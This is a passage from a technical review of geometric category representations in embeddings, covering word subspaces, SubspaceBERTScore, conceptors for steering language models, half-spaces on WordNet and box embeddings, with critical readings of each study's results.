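The subspace's advantage over nearest neighbours is clearer further down the ranking. On unions with word2vec, it places 46.9% of the missing words in the top 1,000, compared with 34.3% for nearest neighbours, and its median rank is much better.

The nearest-neighbour method does better than the subspace at the very top of the ranking, the reverse of the order further down. Ishibashi's thesis also gives the mean reciprocal rank, which depends mostly on the first few places and which the later paper leaves out. With word2vec, the nearest-neighbour method scores 0.021 on single lists and the subspace 0.017. The scores are 0.015 and 0.004 on unions, and 0.018 and 0.017 on intersections. The subspace would therefore be the better choice for collecting hundreds of candidates to check by hand, but not for reading only the first few suggestions.

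The thesis also compares the subspace with models trained on 800 other word lists. On single lists, the subspace with word2vec has a recall of 29.7, compared with 26.6 for the model from *Learning Aggregation Functions* (2020) and 24.2 for the model from *Deep Sets*. The *Learning Aggregation Functions* model has the best mean reciprocal rank on single lists, 0.030. Ishibashi calls the subspace's higher recall surprising, but plain nearest neighbours had already beaten the *Deep Sets* model on this dataset in 2017. The *Deep Sets* model beat nearest neighbours on every measure on the two larger datasets, which have 38,000 and 61,000 words, but Ishibashi did not test subspaces on those.

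### Themes instead of categories

The word lists come from a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. One list contains "daily", "newspaper", "paper", "news" and "press", which share a theme but don't name members of one category. The intersection of a list about golf and another about gambling includes "money", "won", "players", "tournament" and "professional". These words are common in texts on both subjects, but none names something that is both a kind of golf and a kind of gambling.

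The high recall on intersections therefore shows that the method can find vocabulary common to two themes, but it is little evidence of whether the method can find a word that names both a colour and a fruit. The only direct evidence for that is the small demonstration with "orange" in the thesis.

It is also unclear how the intersections were obtained. The published scoring procedure gives every word a score of 0 when the overlap is empty, as it normally is for two five-word lists, so these results too must depend on shared seed words or on the tolerance.

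The fuzzy set's failure on unions may be due to the type of embedding. *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking* (2025) combines two search queries the same way, by taking the larger value in each coordinate. Each coordinate there is the weight of a particular term, so the maximum keeps the important terms of both queries and, unlike addition, doesn't count shared terms twice. A coordinate of a GloVe vector has no such fixed meaning. Rotating all the vectors together would preserve every cosine but change the maxima, whereas the span of a set of words would rotate with them.

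### "Male" and "not male"

The thesis also includes a demonstration with real categories. Ishibashi repeated the sampling test described earlier, using Male alone instead of the union of Male and Female. The baseline selected the words closest to any single member.

| Method | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | brother-in-law, nephews, step-father | father, grandkids, son |
| Nearest neighbour | fiancé, fiancee, aunts | father, females, wife |

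The subspace results are better here than the toy example with "queen" and "uncle" would suggest. With 49 members, the subspace contains many more of the ways in which male words vary, and five of its six results are male. As with the union, though, three words per embedding are little evidence.

Ishibashi and colleagues never measured how well the complement works. The thesis lists three words near "not male" for each embedding: "drunken", "erect" and "nominal" with GloVe, and "Ahnlund", "Confirm" and "Sakowicz" with word2vec. Ishibashi marks all six as acceptable, but almost any random word from the vocabulary would be acceptable too. A more demanding test would be to find the members of one category that are not in another.

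*FUSE* (2025) tests a different method, which trains fuzzy-set embeddings on a hierarchy of concepts. In the test, removing one subcategory from its parent should leave roughly the union of the others. The embeddings captured unions but performed poorly on this complement test.

### From matching words to matching spans

For sentences, Ishibashi and colleagues modified BERTScore, a measure from 2020 that compares the contextual vectors of two sentences' words. For each word in sentence A, BERTScore finds the highest cosine with any word in sentence B. The average of these values is the *recall*, R. The same calculation from B to A gives the *precision*, P. The two combine into the F-score:

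F = 2PR / (P + R)

SubspaceBERTScore replaces the highest cosine with the word's soft membership score in the span of the other sentence. For a sentence A with n words,

R = (score(a₁, span(B)) + … + score(aₙ, span(B))) / n

and P is the same with A and B exchanged. Take "apple, red" and "red, orange" as two tiny sentences in the toy space:

| Word | Compared with | Best match | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
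| apple | red, orange | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| red | red, orange | 1 | 1 |
| red | apple, red | 1 | 1 |
| orange | apple, red | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The F-score is 0.79 with best matches and 0.88 with spans. The difference comes from words that match a combination of the other sentence's words better than any one of them. "Orange", for example, is partly like "apple" and partly like "red", and the span counts both similarities.

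A word never scores lower against the span of a sentence's words than against its best match among them, so the measure is better only if its ranking of sentence pairs is closer to people's. Longer sentences also tend to score higher because they span more dimensions, and SubspaceBERTScore does not correct for this. In BERT's 768 dimensions, a random vector typically scores 0.11 against a span of ten words and 0.26 against a span of fifty.

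### Agreement with human ratings

Ishibashi and colleagues compared the measures on seven English datasets in which people had rated the similarity of sentence pairs. The table shows each measure's average rank correlation with those ratings, using vectors from BERT's last layer. The weighted versions give more influence to words with longer vectors, because those words tend to be more informative. The two "distance" methods calculate the smallest total distance needed to move one sentence's words onto the other's.

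| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Word Mover's Distance | 0.432 |
| Word Rotator's Distance | 0.464 |
| DynaMax (fuzzy sets) | 0.506 |
| BERTScore | 0.506 |
| BERTScore, weighted | 0.511 |
| Cosine between average word vectors | 0.526 |
| SubspaceBERTScore | 0.526 |
| SubspaceBERTScore, weighted | 0.531 |

The subspace F-score does slightly better than BERTScore on all seven datasets, with or without weights. The gains range from 0.008 to 0.033.

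The comparison with plain averaging is less favourable. The unweighted subspace method has the same mean score as averaging. Averaging scores higher on three datasets and the subspace method on four, which doesn't fit the claim in the paper's abstract that subspace operations "consistently outperform vector-based ones". The weighted subspace method is 0.005 ahead, and this is arguably the fairer comparison because an ordinary average also gives longer vectors more weight.

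Only the thesis reports an even simpler baseline, which counts the words two sentences share and uses no embedding. Its average correlation on the same datasets is 0.540. The thesis version of the subspace measure, which adds weighted precision and recall instead of computing an F-score, has 0.532 with BERT. Last-layer BERT vectors are evidently poorly suited to this task, even with a better way of comparing them.

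The choice of embedding matters far more than the choice between averages, fuzzy sets and subspaces. On one of the seven datasets, known as STS-B, the correlations are:

| Method | BERT | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between average word vectors | 0.473 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | 0.446 | 0.798 |
| SubspaceBERTScore | 0.479 | 0.801 |

Replacing best matches with spans raises the correlation by 0.033 for BERT but by only 0.003 for SimCSE. Switching from BERT to SimCSE raises the correlation of every method by more than 0.3. Over all seven datasets, the thesis reports SimCSE correlations of 0.762 for averaging, 0.764 for fuzzy sets and 0.766 for subspaces.

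With static embeddings, subspaces have a larger advantage over averaging. On five of the datasets, the thesis reports correlations (ordinary, not rank) of 0.528 for averaging GloVe vectors, 0.638 for fuzzy sets and 0.643 for subspaces. With word2vec, the figures are 0.615, 0.654 and 0.654. Both set-based methods improve on averaging, but subspaces have almost no lead over fuzzy sets. In the word task, by contrast, the fuzzy-set baseline was much weaker.

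### Judging machine translations

Measures like BERTScore also grade machine translations by comparing each one with a human translation. Ishibashi and colleagues tried this on translations into English from seven languages, using data from a 2018 competition. The average rank correlation with human judgements across the languages rose from 0.365 to 0.372 for the F-score, from 0.353 to 0.358 for precision and from 0.360 to 0.365 for recall.

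In their table, 18 of the 21 scores improved, although they write that all three measures improved for every language. For Chinese, the F-score and precision stayed the same, and for Czech, precision fell from 0.387 to 0.382. The results still favour the subspace overall, though most of the gains are below 0.01.

### Classifying texts by their word subspaces

*Text Classification based on Word Subspace with Term-Frequency* (2018) uses word subspaces to sort texts into classes. The word vectors from all training documents in a class span one subspace, and those from a new document span another. The method assigns the document to the class whose subspace is most similar to its own, as measured by canonical angles. It can compare texts of different lengths, even when they use related words instead of the same ones.

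Shimomoto, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace representation for text classification with limited training data*, applied the idea to BERT vectors to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Their simplest method compares a review's subspace with one subspace for each class. On a collection of 50,000 reviews, it classified 77.5% correctly using BERT as released, compared with 71.7% for a standard classifier using the same model. After they fine-tuned BERT on the reviews, the standard classifier did slightly better, at 92.6% compared with 92.0%.

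On a smaller collection of 2,000 reviews, the results depended heavily on the version of the subspace method:

| Method | BERT fine-tuned? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | no | 55.5% |
| One word subspace per class | no | 77.4% |
| Similarities to all training reviews | no | 86.2% |
| The same, with the classes pushed apart | no | 91.1% |
| Standard classifier | on the 2,000-review collection | 85.6% |
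| Standard classifier | on the 50,000-review collection | 88.1% |

The third method represents each review as a list of similarities between its subspace and the subspace of each training review. It then builds the class subspaces from these lists instead of from word vectors. The fourth method also transforms the lists to make the two classes more distinct. Shimomoto and colleagues explain that words of opposite sentiment often have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts.

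So a subspace method can beat fine-tuning when there is little training data, but the span of a class's words alone is not enough. The last 14 points come from using the individual reviews and the contrast between the classes. This agrees with Sasano and Korhonen's finding that examples of non-members help locate a category. The study covers only film reviews and BERT, so it doesn't show how the methods would compare with a current model.

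### Tests on newer models

No independent group appears to have replicated the experiments of Ishibashi and colleagues, and no one appears to have published a test of their untrained set operations on an embedding model from 2025 or 2026. Ishibashi and colleagues list their use of only BERT and its close relative RoBERTa as a limitation, and suggest trying other models. Some more recent studies test parts of the idea.

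*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) has the most similar test of membership. It takes the vectors of 18 evaluative words, such as "positive", "terrible" and "delightful", from the output tables of several language models, including Llama and Qwen models. It then projects each word's vector onto the span of the other 17 and onto the span of 17 random tokens, and compares the lengths of the two projections. The projections onto the span of the related words were substantially longer in all the models, and the difference was statistically significant.

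This shows that the other words' span contains information about the missing word. However, random tokens are an easy baseline to beat, since they include word fragments and rare strings, while the 18 words are all evaluative and almost all adjectives. A span of unrelated adjectives would be a better control. The list also mixes praise with criticism, so the shared subspace represents evaluation in general, not positive or negative sentiment.

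Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, asked whether ordinary sentence vectors behave like sets. They tested 16 models, nine of them based on large language models, on about 192,000 examples of the overlap, difference and union of two sentences. For example, if one sentence says that Emma walked in the park and took photographs, and another that she walked there and admired the flowers, their overlap is "Emma walked in the park".

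One criterion is that the overlap should be more similar to each sentence than the two sentences are to each other. Another is that the overlap's projection onto a small subspace, the plane spanned by the two sentences' vectors, should lie between those vectors. SBERT, an older type of model trained to compare sentences, met the criteria most consistently and did better than the large language models. As with SimCSE, training on sentence comparison seems to matter more than size. The study represents each sentence as a single vector, so it doesn't test spans of words.

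Moreira and colleagues tested subspace operations on two compact sentence encoders that they had retrained to produce a subspace for each sentence. Besides the test on pairs of statements described earlier, they ran a version that negated one statement in each pair. The subspaces scored 90% to 96%. Ordinary vectors, using subtraction to represent "not", scored 49% to 69%, where 50% is chance.

The training did not include such combinations, but it did push the overlap between the subspaces of contradictory sentences towards zero. This makes contradictory statements nearly orthogonal, which the orthogonal complement needs to work as "not". Word2vec and GloVe have no such training and often give opposites similar vectors. On the task of labelling sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neither, the best subspace model scored 85.8% and the best vector model 85.7%, so subspaces helped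 mainly with combined statements.

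## Conceptors, half-spaces and boxes as alternatives to plain subspaces

A plain subspace keeps a direction completely or drops it, whereas a conceptor can keep it partially. A subspace also gives v and −v the same score, and it has no boundary because it contains every multiple of each of its vectors. Half-spaces and boxes add a sign and a boundary, but they require more than a list of the category's members.

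### Keeping each direction in proportion

Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, introduced the conceptor as a filter for the internal states of a neural network that has learned several patterns. The same construction works for the word vectors of a category. If x stands for a member's vector, the conceptor is the matrix C that minimizes

average of ‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

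where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of C. The first term is smallest when C leaves every member unchanged, and the second when C is zero. The positive number α, called the *aperture*, sets the balance between them.

Let R be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ over the members, and let I be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

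(C − I)R + α⁻²C = 0

Collecting the terms with C gives C(R + α⁻²I) = R, so

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

This formula is easier to understand one direction at a time. The principal directions of R are the components u₁, u₂ and so on that a truncated subspace uses. Each has an energy λ, which is the average squared dot product of the members with that direction. The conceptor multiplies a vector's part along each direction by the gain

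λ / (λ + α⁻²)

The gain is close to 1 when λ is much larger than α⁻² and close to 0 when it is much smaller.

The members (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0) from the discussion of truncation show the effect. Their full span gives (0, 1, 0) a score of 1. The two principal directions have energies of about 1 and 0.000025, which lead to these gains:

| Aperture α | Main direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
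| 1 | 0.50 | 0.000025 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

As the aperture grows without limit, the gain approaches 1 in every direction with any energy and stays at 0 in the others. The conceptor therefore approaches the ordinary projection onto the full span of the members.

The right aperture depends on the lengths of the vectors. Multiplying every word vector by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the aperture by 10, so an aperture that is narrow in one embedding may be wide in another.

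Conceptors still do not distinguish v from −v. A natural membership score is (v · Cv)/‖v‖², which for an ordinary projection is the square of the soft membership score. With the category "male" built from "man" and "king" and an aperture of 1, "queen" scores 0.33 and "uncle" 0.28, so "queen" ranks as more male than "uncle", as it did with the plain subspace.

### NOT, OR and AND

Jaeger defines NOT as I − C, which turns a gain of s into 1 − s. For OR, he adds the two R matrices and computes a new conceptor from the total. AND then follows from De Morgan's law:

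C AND B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

When all gains are 0 or 1, Jaeger's general definitions give the orthogonal complement, the sum space and the intersection.

When a conceptor's gains are strictly between 0 and 1, combining a category with itself changes it. For example, if a direction has energy 1 and the aperture is 1, the gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. Joining two copies of the conceptor by OR doubles the energy to 2 and raises the gain to 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. Ten copies give 0.91. Joining two copies by AND lowers the gain from 0.50 to 0.33. "Fruit and not fruit" isn't empty either, because NOT leaves a gain of 0.50 unchanged, so joining the two by AND also gives 0.33.

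Jaeger proves that De Morgan's laws, double complement, and the commutative and associative laws hold for conceptors. Idempotence and the absorption law, under which "A and (A or B)" equals A, do not hold. The distributive law also fails, as it does for subspaces.

For OR, the growth can sensibly be interpreted as the gain increasing as examples accumulate. When the growth is unwanted, *Transfer between long-term and short-term memory using Conceptors* (Strock, Rougier and Hinaut, 2020) proposes replacing the sum of the two R matrices with a weighted average, so that "fruit or fruit" equals "fruit". However, this change breaks laws that Jaeger's version satisfies. With equal weights, OR with an empty category halves the energy, so a gain of 0.50 falls to 0.33. Grouping also matters, because "(A or B) or C" gives C half the total weight.

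Soft gains don't prevent empty intersections. A conceptor built from five words has only five directions with a gain above 0, and Jaeger's general definition of AND keeps only vectors that lie in both spans. For two unrelated five-word lists in 300 dimensions, the result is almost certainly the zero matrix. Conceptor AND is useful when each category has enough examples to give most directions a gain above 0.

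The short formula for AND is unsafe here because a matrix with zero gains has no inverse. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steers models that control robots, and its pseudocode uses pseudoinverses, which replace 1/0 with 0. If a direction has gain 0 in the first conceptor and 0.5 in the second, the pseudocode gives it a gain of 1/(0 + 2 − 1) = 1, fully keeping a direction that the first conceptor excludes. Jaeger's definition also uses pseudoinverses, but first restricts the calculation to the directions the two conceptors share, which gives the correct value of 0.

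### Conceptors applied to word vectors and language models

The 2018 paper *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* built one conceptor from the words that appear at least 200 times in a 2015 copy of Wikipedia, and applied its NOT to every word vector. On SimLex-999, which tests how well cosines match human ratings of word similarity, GloVe's correlation was 0.41 unmodified, 0.45 after Mu and Viswanath's deletion of the top directions, and 0.49 after conceptor negation. Conceptor negation scored best in 12 of 14 comparisons on seven such datasets.

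The conceptor also helped sort words into categories. On a set of 402 concepts in 21 categories, the share of GloVe words grouped correctly rose from 86% to 87% with deletion and to 91% with the conceptor. But the clustering started from the true centres of the categories, so these percentages are higher than a user without labels could expect.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, applied conceptors to the hidden states of two older language models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They prompted each model with demonstrations of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and collected the hidden states at the last token. They then compared two ways of making the model perform the task without demonstrations. One added the average of the collected states to the model's current state, and the other multiplied the current state by a conceptor computed from the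 collected states.

| Task (GPT-J) | Adding the average | Adding the average, after subtracting a general mean | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| antonyms | 21% | 31% | 52% |
| country to capital | 32% | 64% | 82% |
| English to French | 19% | 34% | 59% |

These are the best accuracies over all layers and settings. Postmus and Abreu also tested three combined tasks, where the AND of two conceptors did better than the average of two steering vectors, but it beat a steering vector computed from examples of the combined task on only one of the three.

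### Steering by sentiment and political leaning

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues applied the method to the broader concepts of sentiment, political leaning and depression in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (May 2026). They built each conceptor from 100 pairs of sentences with opposite meanings, pooling both sides. They steered two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and scored the text with a classifier. The table gives the share of 500 new prompts on which the steered text scored higher than the unsteered text.

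| Concept | Model | Conceptor | Adding the concept's mean | Adding that mean minus a neutral mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | 2B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| sentiment | 9B | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| political leaning | 2B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| political leaning | 9B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| depression | 2B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| depression | 9B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The conceptor wins every comparison, but clearly only for sentiment and for political leaning in the larger model.

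Strong steering can also make a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Adding the mean caused this in 58% of the settings tested, and adding the difference of means did in 30%. Blending the conceptor's output with the original state lowered the rate to 13%. Replacing the state entirely with the conceptor's output steered more strongly but caused repetition in 38% of settings, so conceptors were more stable than adding the difference of means only when blended.

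These conceptors were also only slightly soft. At an aperture of 10, the gains for sentiment in the smaller model summed to 196.4 on average across layers, out of a maximum of 200 for 200 sentences. A conceptor with those gains is almost the plain projection onto the span of its examples.

To test the Boolean operations, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions with one answer for both concepts, one for each concept alone and one neutral answer. They measured the model's probability for each answer.

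| Concepts | Overlap of the subspaces | Operation | Target answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| political leaning, sentiment | 0.19 | AND | both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| political leaning, sentiment | 0.19 | sentiment AND NOT political | sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| abortion, LGBTQ rights | 0.50 | AND | both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| abortion, LGBTQ rights | 0.50 | abortion AND NOT LGBTQ | abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

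They conclude that AND works better when the subspaces overlap more. The results don't support this, since AND raised the probability of the target answer by 0.06 for the low-overlap pair and by 0.05 for the high-overlap pair.

It is also unclear what AND computed. Each conceptor has at most 200 directions with a gain above 0, while the smaller model's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions. By Jaeger's definition, the AND of two such conceptors is almost certainly zero. The formula in the paper uses inverses that these matrices don't have, so the result depends on how the code handled the missing inverses. AND NOT has a sound definition here, because the NOT of a conceptor has a gain above 0 in every direction.

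In November, largely the same team published *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether the extra directions matter. Keeping twenty directions instead of one preserved 7 to 15 percentage points more of the squared length of new sentences' hidden states, but it didn't improve steering. An AI judge compared steered and unsteered responses to 596 inputs for each of five models. The table shows how often it judged the steered response to express the intended side more strongly.

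| Method | Wins |
|---|---|
| Full conceptor | 47.1% |
| Conceptor reduced to one direction | 50.1% |
| Three methods based on averages | 11.8% to 14.4% |
| Asking for it in the prompt | 74.4% |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 75.1% |

The one-direction version of the conceptor also has an advantage over averages, so that advantage cannot come from the number of directions. Prompting worked better when the only goal was to change a model's output.

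The same paper measures the effect of centring. For sentiment in the smaller Gemma model, the researchers took twenty directions from positive sentences alone. These captured 52% of the difference between positive and negative in new text when the researchers subtracted the positive sentences' own mean, and 78% when they subtracted a mean shared by positive and negative sentences. Directions from pooled sentences captured 75%, so most of the apparent benefit of pooling came from keeping the offset between the two groups.

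### Half-spaces: categories with a sign and a threshold

A *half-space* is the set of vectors on one side of a flat boundary, those v for which v · d ≥ τ, where d is a direction and τ a threshold. Xiong represents a category as the set of vectors that satisfy one such inequality for each of the category's attributes.

For example, with the earlier coordinates for human, gender, royal and family, we can define a word as "male" if its gender coordinate is at least 0, and as "royal" if its royal coordinate is at least 0.5.

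| Word | Male? | Royal? | Male and royal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | yes | no | no |
| king | yes | yes | yes |
| queen | no | yes | no |
| uncle | yes | no | no |

All four answers in the last column are right, and "royal and not male" contains "queen". A word is in the intersection of two categories if it passes every test of both. Negation is simple for a single attribute, but "not a king" means failing at least one of several tests, and the region of words that do so is generally not an intersection of half-spaces.

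Xiong takes the rest of the structure from *formal concept analysis*, a mathematical theory that describes a category by its members and the attributes they all share. The categories form a *lattice*, in which any two have a largest common subcategory, their *meet*, and a smallest category that contains both, their *join*. Xiong's lattice representation hypothesis is that the embeddings of language models encode such a lattice through attribute directions and thresholds. Like the sum space, a join can contain more than the union of its parts. For example, the smallest category that contains sparrows and robins may be songbirds, which also includes finches.

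The thresholds also solve part of the arbitrary-origin problem. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, adding the same suitable vector to every embedding sets all the thresholds to 0 without changing any answer.

To find an attribute's direction, Xiong subtracts the average vector of objects that lack the attribute from the average of those that have it, then gives less weight to directions in which the objects vary widely. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average positions along the resulting direction. The method thus uses non-members, which had greatly helped Sasano and Korhonen's classifiers.

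### Tests on WordNet

Xiong tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral) on five parts of WordNet, each with 1,009 to 7,704 objects. WordNet doesn't list attributes such as "can fly", so Xiong used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to choose 60 to 184 attributes for each part and label every object. The first test therefore measures how well each model's vectors reproduce GPT-4o's labels, including any that are wrong.

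The second test is to decide whether one category contains another. The score is high when the attributes that are strong in the broader category are also strong in the narrower one. The correct answers come from WordNet. The table gives F-scores in percent, as ranges over the three models. The baseline uses simple averages, and random directions mostly score around 50 or below.

| Part of WordNet | Attributes: half-spaces | Attributes: baseline | Containment: half-spaces | Containment: baseline |
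|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 82–83 | 50–64 | 72–77 | 63–67 |
| plants | 82–83 | 51–63 | 57–71 | 61–64 |
| food | 78–80 | 51–68 | 62–76 | 51–56 |
| events | 70–72 | 52–64 | 62–68 | 55–59 |
| cognition | 74–75 | 56–68 | 61–70 | 53–57 |

The half-spaces score higher than the baseline in every comparison except the containment test for plants with Mistral, where they score 57 and the baseline 61. The attribute results are good evidence that a direction and a threshold can recover many ordinary properties, particularly of physical things. Among Llama 3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did only slightly better on physical things but much better on events and cognition.

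A third test ranked candidates for the meet and join of 200 pairs of categories in each part of WordNet. The half-space method placed the right answers higher than averaging did. Xiong plots these results but doesn't give the numbers.

This ranking test is weaker evidence for the theory because its formulas contradict Xiong's definition, which says that the meet of two categories must satisfy the attributes of both. Suppose "royal" has the attribute profile (1, 0) and "male" has (0, 1). Their meet should take the larger value for each attribute, which gives (1, 1). But the test takes the smaller value, which gives (0, 0), a profile that requires no attributes. It uses the larger value for the join instead.

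The formulas for intersection and union should be swapped, because a profile lists a category's attributes, and a narrower category has more of them. Taking the minimum would be correct for intersection if the values were one object's degrees of membership in the two categories.

The choice of pairs may also have made the task easier. Xiong selected only pairs with a common subcategory, and WordNet's animal section is nearly a tree, with 7,342 objects and 7,473 "is a" links. In a tree, two categories share a subcategory only if one contains the other, so many of the pairs were probably nested.

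Xiong's examples suggest that the joins are more reliable than the meets. The top results for the join of "dog" and "wolf" include "predator", "animal" and "canine", which are all sensible. The top results for the meet are "dog", "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", none of which is a kind of wolf. The method also assumes that each attribute has a single direction, and Xiong notes that this may not suit cyclic concepts such as the months.

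### Boxes: regions with a volume

A *box embedding* gives each word a region instead of a point. The region is defined by a range of values in each coordinate, so it is a rectangle in two dimensions and a box in three. Two boxes intersect where their ranges overlap in every coordinate, and a box's volume is the product of the lengths of its ranges.

Suppose the box for "colour" covers 0 to 3 in the first coordinate and 0 to 2 in the second, and the box for "fruit" covers 2 to 4 and 1 to 4. Each has volume 6. They overlap from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 2, so "colour and fruit" has volume 1. "Fruit and not colour", which was empty for the toy subspaces, has volume 6 − 1 = 5, and "colour or fruit" has volume 6 + 6 − 1 = 11. The region for "or" isn't a box, but every point in it lies in at least one of the two boxes.

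*Word2Box* (Dasgupta, Boratko and colleagues, 2021) learns such boxes from text. Training makes a word's box overlap with the boxes of the words that occur around it. If boxes had sharp edges, two that don't touch would have an overlap of exactly zero, and a small adjustment wouldn't change it. The training algorithm would then have no information about which direction to move them. *Word2Box* therefore makes the edges random, so that each point has a probability of lying inside a box.

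For the soft boxes, "and" multiplies the probabilities, "not" subtracts the probability from 1, and "or" computes p + q − pq. A point with probability 0.5 of being in a box therefore has probability 0.25 of being in the intersection of that box with itself. Like conceptors, soft boxes thus violate idempotence, which boxes with sharp edges satisfy.

To test set operations, they wrote 124 word problems, each with a target answer. For example, "property" should rank high for the union of "asset" and "attribute". They compared the target's rank under their method with its rank under six simple formulas for word2vec vectors, such as addition or subtraction.

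| Operation | Problems | Share in which boxes ranked the target higher |
|---|---|---|
| intersection | 20 | 90% to 100%, depending on the vector formula |
| union | 52 | 80% to 98% |
| difference | 52 | 65% to 92% |

The lowest figure, 65%, is for subtraction, the obvious vector formula for a difference. None of the six formulas used spans or orthogonal negation, so the test doesn't show whether boxes are better than subspaces. Individual results can be impressive, though. The best matches for "bank" without "river" include "barclays", "hsbc" and "banking", and the intersection of "tongue" and "body" gives "eye", "mouth" and "ear".

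The main drawback of boxes is that they must be trained. Dasgupta and colleagues trained more than 60 models for each method to find good settings, using ten passes over a text of 0.9 billion tokens. A box also needs two numbers per coordinate, so they compared 64-dimensional boxes with 128-dimensional vectors. Most importantly, training boxes creates a new embedding. A researcher can compute a subspace or a conceptor from the vectors of an existing language model, but training boxes on text doesn't show how that model represents categories.

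### How the representations compare

| Representation | Tells v from −v? | Boundary? | Graded membership? | Set laws | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subspace | no | no | yes, by angle | most hold, but not the distributive law | members' vectors |
| Conceptor | no | no | yes, with a gain for each direction | De Morgan and double complement hold; idempotence and distributivity fail | members' vectors and an aperture |
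| Half-spaces | yes | yes | yes, if the thresholds are soft | intersection is exact; the join can exceed the union; "not" is simple only for one attribute | examples with and without each attribute |
| Boxes with sharp edges | yes | yes | no | all hold, but unions and complements are generally not boxes | training a new embedding |
| Boxes with soft edges | yes | gradual | yes | De Morgan and double complement hold; idempotence and distributivity fail | training a new embedding |

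## Whether language models store categories in linear subspaces

The oldest evidence for linear structure comes from static embeddings, where king − man + woman lands near "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?*, took the differences within ten female/male word pairs, including "she" and "he", and found that a single direction accounts for most of their variation. They called this direction the gender subspace. It contains differences between words, so it is not a category subspace for "male" or "female".

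For categories in modern language models, it helps to separate three claims:

- **Linear readout:** a flat boundary separates the vectors of members from those of non-members.
- **Few dimensions:** the members' vectors vary in only a few of the model's thousands of directions.
- **Set operations:** the sum space, intersection and orthogonal complement of category subspaces match the union, intersection and complement of the categories.

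None of these guarantees the next. A flat boundary can separate two categories even if their members spread over every dimension, and two low-dimensional subspaces can share a direction even if the categories they represent have no members in common.

### Concepts as vectors with a length

In their 2025 paper on categorical concepts, Park and colleagues start from the requirement that adding a vector for "animal" to the context vector should make animal words more likely as the next word. It should not change the odds of "dog" relative to "cat", since a vector that did would represent something more specific than "animal".

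This requirement determines much of the geometry. A word with unembedding vector γ(y) has a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), so adding v to the context vector λ multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by

exp(v · (γ(dog) − γ(cat)))

The odds stay the same only if "dog" and "cat" have the same dot product with v. By the same argument, all animal words have the same dot product with v, and all other words share another. A suitable choice of origin makes the value for the other words 0. Park and colleagues then scale v so that its dot product with each animal word equals the squared length of v.

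Two invented dimensions are enough for an example. Let every mammal word be (1, 1), every bird word (1, −1) and every other word (0, 0). The concept vectors are then (1, 0) for "animal", (1, 1) for "mammal" and (1, −1) for "bird", with these dot products:

| Word | animal | mammal | bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| any mammal | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| any bird | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference mammal − animal is (0, 1), which is at right angles to "animal". Park and colleagues prove that every subcategory's vector is its parent's vector plus a vector at right angles to the parent's, provided that exact concept vectors exist and the dot product is suitable. The difference between two subcategories, such as mammal − bird = (0, 2), is also at right angles to their parent's vector.

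They represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, by a *polytope*, which contains all weighted averages of the alternatives' vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Two alternatives give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. A polytope with one more corner than it has dimensions is called a *simplex*. In the example, the segment runs from (1, 1) to (1, −1). It does not pass through the origin, and its nearest point to the origin is (1, 0), the vector for "animal".

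The theory thus describes a category as a polytope rather than a span. In the example, the animal words span the whole plane, including (0, 1), the difference between a mammal and an animal in general. The polytope has a boundary and is offset from the origin, and the signed dot product with "animal" is 1 for members and 0 for everything else.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, using the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. Each concept had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. Because a model's predictions do not determine the origin or the angles between unembedding vectors, they first had to choose both. They subtracted the vocabulary mean and applied *whitening*, a linear map that gives the vocabulary equal variance in every direction:

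g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

For each concept, the researchers used 70% of the words to find a vector along which members score high and vary little. They then took the dot product of each remaining word's vector with this one and divided it by this vector's squared length. The theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most noun concepts in Gemma, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, held-out words also averaged close to 0.

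This is strong evidence for linear readout, since the held-out words weren't used to find the direction. It agrees with Xiong's half-space tests, which used attributes instead of categories. But readout needs only one direction for each concept, so the result doesn't show how many dimensions a category's members occupy.

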